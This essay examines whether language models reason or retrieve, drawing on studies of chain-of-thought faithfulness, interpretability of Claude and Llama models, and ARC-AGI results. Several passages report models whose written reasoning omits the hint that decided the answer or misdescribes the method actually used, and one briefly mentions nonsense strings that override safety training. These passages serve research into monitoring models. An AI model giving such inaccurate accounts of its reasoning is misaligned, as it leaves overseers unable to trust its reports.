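As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the chain of thought as an addition to the prompt. Adding certain text after a question may make the right answer more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text. The text need not be readable. They cite strings of apparent nonsense that override models' safety training as evidence that unreadable text can have strong effects.

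This description is probably true, but it does not exclude reasoning. Everything in a prompt affects a language model by changing the probabilities of what comes next. If the model has written that the remainder is 1, "day 5" becomes more likely, and this helps because the remainder is correct. The theory described earlier, in which a transformer uses its own text as memory, also shows how content could matter, though it only establishes what a network could do. The group overlooks this theory when it says that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution.

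Kambhampati's argument is stronger against the assumption that the model uses words with their ordinary meanings. A network could store results in a code in which English words stand for something else. The answer would then depend heavily on the content of the text, but a reader would misunderstand it.

### How many steps affect the answer

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested each step separately instead of replacing the whole text. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, asked the model for its answer at that point, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They then repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects.

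Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.95 after the real step and 0.94 after the altered one, a difference of 0.01. When the earlier steps are altered too, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, a difference of 0.40. The step's score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.205. The step is unnecessary when the earlier steps are intact, but it can support the answer when they are altered, so the step gets some credit.

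The researchers called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Kimi-K2.6 is a very large model, so the result is not limited to small models. Steps in which a model appeared to check its work could also be decorative. In some tests, the check was correct but the model still followed an earlier mistake.

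Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The content of the text therefore matters at least some of the time, because otherwise it would make no difference which steps the researchers removed.

A low score does not prove that a step was useless, either. In the test, the model must answer immediately after the step, so the score doesn't measure how the step affects what the model would write next. For example, deciding to try factoring may be essential to finding a solution but unnecessary once the factors are written down. For the same reason, a model may be able to answer from a shortened text that it could not have written without the missing steps.

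Zhao and colleagues also found some evidence that many of the steps are dispensable. After they further trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains of thought, its average response to new mathematics problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. They describe their scores as approximate and do not claim to have found every way a step can influence an answer.

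### When the test changes the process

A step can also look useless because the model has another way to get the same result. Removing the step then leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model was using it.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that a model can rely more on a second way of reaching its answer when someone tampers with the first. The Brown University team asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the 511 at the start of the middle sum to 611. A model that uses the number in its text should continue with 641.

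Across the five steps tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it wrote the original number about half the time. It had evidently worked out that number another way too.

The team then let the model continue after the change and classified 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3% the model explicitly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the rest it reached the right answer without pointing out the error. In one case, the altered text had 252 + 500 in place of 252 + 175, and the model continued with "− 325", which corrects the total and looks like a justification for an answer it already had.

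The most important experiment changed the model's attention pattern. In the middle sum, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use the attention pattern from unaltered sums, the figure rose to 73.3%. With a pattern from other altered sums, it was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern did not alone cause the rise.

This suggests that the model normally relies on the written number, but less so when the number is wrong. An experimenter who changes a number and sees no effect may therefore wrongly conclude that the model never used the original number. Zhao and colleagues also changed numbers, so their method may count too many steps as decorative.

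Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm by experiment how a model works when nobody interferes with it. Their evidence has this weakness, because forcing a pattern of attention is an interference and could activate a process the model does not normally use. The sums were also easy enough that the model might have solved them without writing anything. A harder problem leaves fewer other ways to reach the answer, and the team cites evidence that written steps matter more on harder tasks.

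### Influences that the text leaves out

*Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A. When a model appeared to have used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

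In the other cases, the text probably justified an answer that came from the hint. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible chain of thought may omit what decided the answer. It shows little about problems that a model can solve only by working through them, because copying a hint takes no written steps.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such tests, cites an earlier comparison with a similar result and says that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

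Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to be faithful. When training rewards only the final answer, a chain of thought has to help produce that answer, which it can do without being complete. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly says that models use chains of thought for serial computation, but that what the chains contain depends on the pressures of training. The paper's training method made it easier to predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought, so unfaithfulness results at least partly from how developers train models.

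### Solving problems without visible steps

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found in November that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, any reasoning it does on that problem takes place inside the network. This weakens the idea that the written steps are the reasoning. When the model does write out steps for such a problem, they may be a justification, a backup or a habit. The idea holds up better for problems that need more sequential steps than the network's layers can carry out.

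But the absence of visible steps is not evidence for retrieval, because these experiments test where the calculation takes place, not where the answer or procedure came from. The model that solved 3SUM while writing only dots had trained on ten million examples. There are 10³⁶ possible lists of twelve three-digit numbers, so it must have calculated its answers rather than remembered them.

Chollet could still call this retrieval, because the model had learned from its training examples how to add the pairs. But he could say the same if the model had written out every sum.

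## What has been found inside the networks

If a model can work out an answer without writing out the steps, its text cannot show how it did so. Anyone who runs an open model can record every number inside it as it works, but the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the numbers represent and which ones produce the answer.

### Finding a feature and changing it

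A single unit of the network, or neuron, is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked around this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons with 30 million units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these units respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or sums ending in 5. The team calls the units features and labels each one by reading the passages that activate it.

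A feature can be active without contributing to the answer. For example, a model that reads "Dallas" may represent Texas simply because the two words often go together. The team therefore traces backward from the answer to the features that influenced it to diagram the likely steps. It then tests the diagram on the original model by suppressing a feature, or adding one that the prompt would not normally activate, and checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

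The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain how attention selects which tokens to draw on. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, so the examples show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

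Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may have learned a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", since the three words often appear together.

The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

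The team then asked the same question about Oakland, which is in California, and noted which features represented the state. When the team returned to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still said Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The diagram also contained such a link, so the model was using both the two-step route and the shortcut.

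Other researchers have since found the same steps in an open model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked directly with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 influential ones with clear meanings. These fell into the same groups that Anthropic had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Across 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

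The same researchers automated the procedure in *ADAG* (2026). Before they interfered, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off one group of neurons for capitals made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a model can only look up whole answers, but weaker evidence against Chollet's 2024 position. Each step recalls a fact, and "find the state, then its capital" may itself be a procedure the models learned from many questions about American geography.

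*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) made the task harder by not naming the facts to join. For example, a puzzle might pair Dallas with Austin and Oakland with Sacramento, then give Miami for the model to complete. Google's Gemma-2-27B reached high accuracy after 20 examples, and the paper presents evidence that the model first forms a representation of the unmentioned middle term, which in this puzzle would be the state. So a model can sometimes work out which two lookups to combine, at least among familiar facts.

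Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude could prepare a word well before writing it. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The team then added features for a different final word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The team found features for upcoming rhyme words in only about half the poems it examined. Still, the results show that a model that produces one token at a time can be working toward a later one, which tends to be overlooked when the process is described as "predicting the next word".

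### How models add

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates a sum near 92 by treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60. The other uses only the last digits, retrieving the memorized fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two calculations as before. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, but its account of carrying the 1 came from the method taught in schools. The team's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it but learned to add through adjustments to its weights,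 and nothing in its training required the two to agree.

This is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its own method. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model wrote the description after giving the answer. Steps written before the answer can affect it, even if the model would later describe them badly.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model was therefore using the same small learned rule in sums and in citations. However, such citations are common in training text, so this does not show that the model could use the rule in a new kind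 of problem.

Older models also add by combining rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely. The team called the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning rules of thumb.

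Rules this vague can still give an exact answer. The team's running example is 226 − 68. The first rule in the table below is the one just mentioned, and the other two are invented for illustration. Each rule adds one vote to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
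| The result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, and it is the right answer. Without the last rule, 158 and 168 would tie. In the real model, other rules might break the tie, which helps explain why accuracy fell only partway when Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points, much more than on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched the problem, whatever their rule type, brought accuracy close to zero.

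The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the problems it got right, but the neurons matching the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The team had instead expected the model to fail on problems that few rules covered.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorize sums nor follow a robust algorithm. About half a million pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, too many for a few thousand neurons to store one each. But the models' rules are much narrower than the column method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length. By Mitchell's stricter standard, these models do not reason about addition.

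Each rule is a memorized pattern, as the retrieval view would predict, but together the rules form a procedure that the models probably did not copy from any textbook. However, this procedure developed gradually during training, and Chollet has always accepted that training builds new programs. The finding therefore does not settle whether a model can build a new program while answering.

How a model adds may also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. Llama 3 takes in any number up to 999 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the column method needs. The team says that a model that takes in one digit at a time might work differently. The experiments also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that writes out its working can add column by column.

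### Which training documents influence an answer

Researchers can also ask which training documents made a model's answer more likely. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but that takes a whole training run for each document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the effect mathematically in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. They then ranked 5 million of the training documents by their influence on each response.

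The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For mathematical questions, the team found the answer among the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

The documents that did influence the mathematical answers tended to show a method, or similar working with other numbers. Some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), it is (8 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3. For each of the 20 slope questions, the top 100 documents for the larger model included at least one that gave this procedure as a formula or in code. For the smaller model, this was true of 16 questions. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, since the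 same formula works for any pair of points, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval. They have good evidence for this if retrieval means finding a stored answer. But the evidence also fits Chollet's view that models draw on a store of programs, since one would expect them to learn those programs from documents that teach procedures. The study shows that the models had learned skills that work on new inputs, but it does not test whether they can recombine those skills, because every question followed a familiar method. A more decisive experiment would take a problem that needs two procedures and check whether any influential document uses both.

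Ruis and colleagues considered whether the models had instead copied their mathematical answers from rare pages outside the sample of 5 million documents, but they think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 two-step arithmetic questions, they found the result of at least one step in sampled documents that had not ranked among the top 500. They also doubt that a model would need rare pages to subtract or multiply small numbers. However, their estimates leave out training after pretraining, and neither model was a reasoning model of the current kind.

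### Joining two facts without writing anything

The Dallas question has a weakness as a test, because many texts mention Dallas and Austin together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (first posted in 2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people. One statement was that Russ is married to Hay, and another, in a separate document, was that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included questions that combined two such facts about 450 other couples. The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well when they could write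 out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they knew both facts.

In other versions of the experiment, Llama 3 8B could sometimes join two invented facts silently if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also did so about 20% of the time when only the first fact was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional woman's favorite programming language was Scala, and it already knew from pretraining who had created Scala. No text could have linked her to Scala's creator, so the model must have joined the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can understate models' abilities and that real-world questions can overstate them.

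They suspect that the failures occur because the middle term has two roles. When a model learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find the birthplace, it must use "Hay" as an input, and the network may represent the name differently in each role.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this kind of mismatch in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on made-up facts. Its lower layers computed the middle term correctly, and its upper layers could use that term if the second fact had also appeared as a second step during training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the upper layers had learned only to pass on a finished answer, and the network failed. The team largely solved the problem by running the network's internal results through the same layers again.

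Zhang and Chen (2026) ran what appears to be a harder test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, and looping did not help. Their questions used middle terms that had not appeared in any two-step training example, and both standard and looped transformers answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed a network that passes the middle term to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input token. Two of its three variants answered nearly every question when training rewarded only the final answer. With training on every token, as in ordinary pretraining, accuracy rose and then declined.

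Writing out the steps has a similar effect, because "Hay" then becomes an ordinary input token. This helps explain why models that fail without writing out the steps succeed when they do.

A model that fails to join facts may still have the ability to do so. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) added a small set of trainable weights to one layer of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on questions that chained two to five fictional facts rose from 41.2% to 97.4%. On chains of six facts, longer than any used in training, accuracy rose from 23% to 88%. Because the weights were added to only one layer, they seem more likely to have brought out an existing ability than to have created a new one, though the result does not prove this.

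Pretraining alone may teach models very little reasoning. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens each. The test prompt contained all the necessary facts. It gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. No model reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The best 8-billion-weight transformers got about half the questions right, but mostly lost this advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning early in pretraining. These were base models trained on ordinary text, so the result doesn't show what they could have learned from later training.

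### Reasoning models and the largest systems

A reasoning model is harder to trace because its chain of thought may take thousands of passes through the network. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that fully tracing long chains takes a lot of computation, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that the method takes a lot of human labor and covers only individual examples. The second paper also cites a 2024 finding that models can follow their written steps and a shortcut at the same time, with the two routes meeting in later layers. This might be why GPT-OSS-20B often kept to the right number after Kang and colleagues altered its written sums.

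For long chains, researchers use coarser tools. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) mentions simple classifiers trained to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether an intermediate step is correct. It also mentions a study in which researchers took features linked to reasoning from runs with a chain of thought and put them into runs without one. Venhoff and colleagues similarly adjusted a base model's activity to make it check results or set smaller goals. Such experiments can show that a certain kind of activity helps, but they do not show how a model assembles the solution to an unfamiliar problem.

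According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed studies cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and there is still a substantial gap between explaining GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and explaining how the most advanced systems reason. As in the experiments on combining skills, a small model's success is better evidence about the largest models than its failure is. GPT-6 Astra can presumably combine two facts internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but it might not share Llama 3 8B's trouble with invented facts.

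Further training may have replaced the arithmetic rules with a more general method in current models, or it may only have added more rules. Either change could raise scores on ordinary sums, so higher scores would not show which one had occurred.

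## Results on tasks designed to be new to the model

Outsiders can't fully trace a leading model's calculations or search its training data, but they can test it on problems its developers have not seen. Chollet built the ARC tests for this purpose, and ARC Prize bases its official scores on tasks it keeps private.

### A grid puzzle and a game

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Every grid has three rows of three cells, and each row of the input contains one gray cell. In the output, the whole row takes a color that depends on where the gray cell was. If left means red, middle means yellow and right means green, then an input with gray cells on the right, left and left, from top to bottom, becomes a green row above two red ones. The solver has to notice from the examples that the gray cell's position determines the color.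 A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each color.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept this format but made the puzzles more complex, often with several rules to apply in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for one of these puzzles, compared with 30 for one of the first version's, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the third version.

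In the games of ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The only instructions are that this is a game and that the goal is to win. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out what the keys do, and that the goal is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

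The designers tried to make every game new. To check this, they looked for a single program that could play two of the games and was at most half as long as separate programs for both. If they found one, they considered the two games too similar. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

### Scoring against people

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model earns (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If the model needs 20, it earns 25%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

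According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the person in this formula at the launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best player's result depended partly on luck. Under the original cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it explains hardly any of the later progress.

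The median includes only players who finished the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical person's performance. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On cd82, 8 of 11 finished. Alberto, however, writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people have finished each one.

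### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Progress on the grid puzzles was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by having a computer try enormous numbers of small programs. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, shortly before o3's much higher score. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder). Competition entries, which have to run offline, also caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

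ARC-AGI-3 went the same way within months:

| Model | 2026 | Standard test | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at launch | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | – | 100% |

The early failures looked a lot like retrieval. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning in them. The models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Pong or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. By its fourth move in the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container, and by its sixth, the key that applied the paint. But it never combined the two actions into a plan, much as the small models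 in OMEGA could not combine the skills they had.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it in the notes it carried from one move to the next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms that it had labeled by color. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra built a program for a maze game in stages. It first wrote code to find a path, then added rules for combat and later for moving guards, and it checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen.

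Astra also learned quickly, needing 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median human player who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded. This figure comes from a run in which Astra kept its reasoning between moves, and the 62.7% run may have been less efficient.

### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can run. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move and carries forward only the model's notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

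OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With it, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of cd82, where no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. OpenAI's score of 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%, rather than three times as in the title, so the two scores are probably not directly comparable.

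Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly objects that much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. She also reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch, though the two Astra scores come from ARC Prize's own runs. Her strongest evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness.

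The adapter contains no information about the games and mainly helps the model remember, so the benefit does not mean that the harness solved them. With reasoning set to "none", there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the benefit must have come from remembering more of the conversation. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and would surely have done worse if they could not.

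A harness can do more than that. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on a third game. Chollet's rule would exclude such harnesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to setups made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. By that rule, the 99.9% is a fair result. The 62.7% still suggests that Astra is much worse at deciding what to write down for later than at working out a game.

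### Familiarity with the format

Private tasks prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but they may not prevent it from practicing on very similar tasks. For the grid puzzles, the launch paper describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. New test puzzles would then closely resemble puzzles in the training data. Chollet excluded this possibility in 2024 when he said what would change his mind.

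Some evidence suggests that models have learned the grid format well. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes Gemini 3 calling the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, ARC's usual colors for them, although the prompt had not mentioned colors or ARC. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of its score therefore depended on the familiar digits, but it still solved about four-fifths as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never been trained on.

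The best evidence on the games comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot establish what data the company used.

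Astra came out two months later, so the same suspicion applies. By practicing on many invented games, a model could learn to test each key, look for a goal and keep careful notes, but it could not learn the rules of a particular private game unless the practice games happened to include them. Astra would still have had to work out those rules and how they fit together. A model that treated each game as the nearest familiar one, as GPT-5.5 did, would rarely have beaten the median player.

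### Correct answers from unintended rules

Models can also reach the right answer through a shortcut instead of the rule a puzzle was designed to test. Beger and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute gave three models from 2025 the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The puzzles are simpler than ARC's, and each is built around an idea such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the answers right, slightly more than the 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people.

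In one puzzle, the input is a row of colors, each represented by an arbitrary digit, and the answer is the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed taking the second smallest of the digits that occur least often. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it relied on the numerical order of the digits, which means nothing in the puzzle. Another puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by color code, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

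These are poor generalizations, but they are weak evidence of retrieval. Textbooks don't teach the rule of taking the second smallest of the rarest digits, so Claude probably built it from counting and sorting. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people saw pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. In addition, about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify.

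When the models received images, the problem reversed, and accuracy understated how often they had worked out the intended rule. With tools for running code, o3 answered only 29% of the puzzles correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%.

Solving a puzzle is also stronger evidence that a model understands the rule if the model can use that rule in other ways. *PotARCin*, by Beger and colleagues, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each model had to solve the puzzle and then pass five more tests of its rule: write a program for it, recognize valid examples, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backward from an output. The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on 21 to 58%. They passed all five on 1 to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

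Part of the drop comes from requiring several successes in a row, as with *Humanity's First Exam*, and the researchers have no figures for people on the five tests. They mostly used low reasoning effort and started a new conversation for each test, so a model had to work out the rule again every time. The drop is therefore better evidence that models are unreliable than that they cannot find rules.

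In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness in open models. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If errors were random, a model with that accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently learned some rules well enough to apply them repeatedly. The models' internal activity was also similar for puzzles that needed the same kind of operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. Such a store of reusable operations is consistent with both retrieval and recombination.

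### Cost and closed worlds

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Since thinking does not count as an action, Astra could in principle have tried out a great many moves in its reasoning, but the high cost does not establish that it had to. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one grid puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while a more expensive version of the model used 138,000.

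ARC-AGI-3 also measures only how much experience a player needs within a game, not what the player learned beforehand. A model that had practiced on thousands of similar games could finish in fewer actions than people and still be a much less efficient learner by Chollet's definition.

The games are also unusually well defined. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. ARC Prize gives this as a reason not to call Astra AGI. It also limits what the result can show about research or business, where people often have to decide what the goal should be.

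### Which versions of the retrieval view survive

Astra's play contradicts the claim that a language model cannot assemble a new procedure while answering. Even if Astra was retrieving a general skill for working out unfamiliar games, that skill includes finding new rules and combining them, an ability Chollet had said models lacked.

His later view, that models can recombine their knowledge but only very weakly, still fairly describes how Opus 4.7 played cd82, but it does not describe Astra, at least in games of this kind. The argument in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only where their training covers the subject fits Astra only if its training covered such games. It may have, and one way to find out would be to test Astra on private games in a format its developers have never seen, as Ning did with Opus 5.

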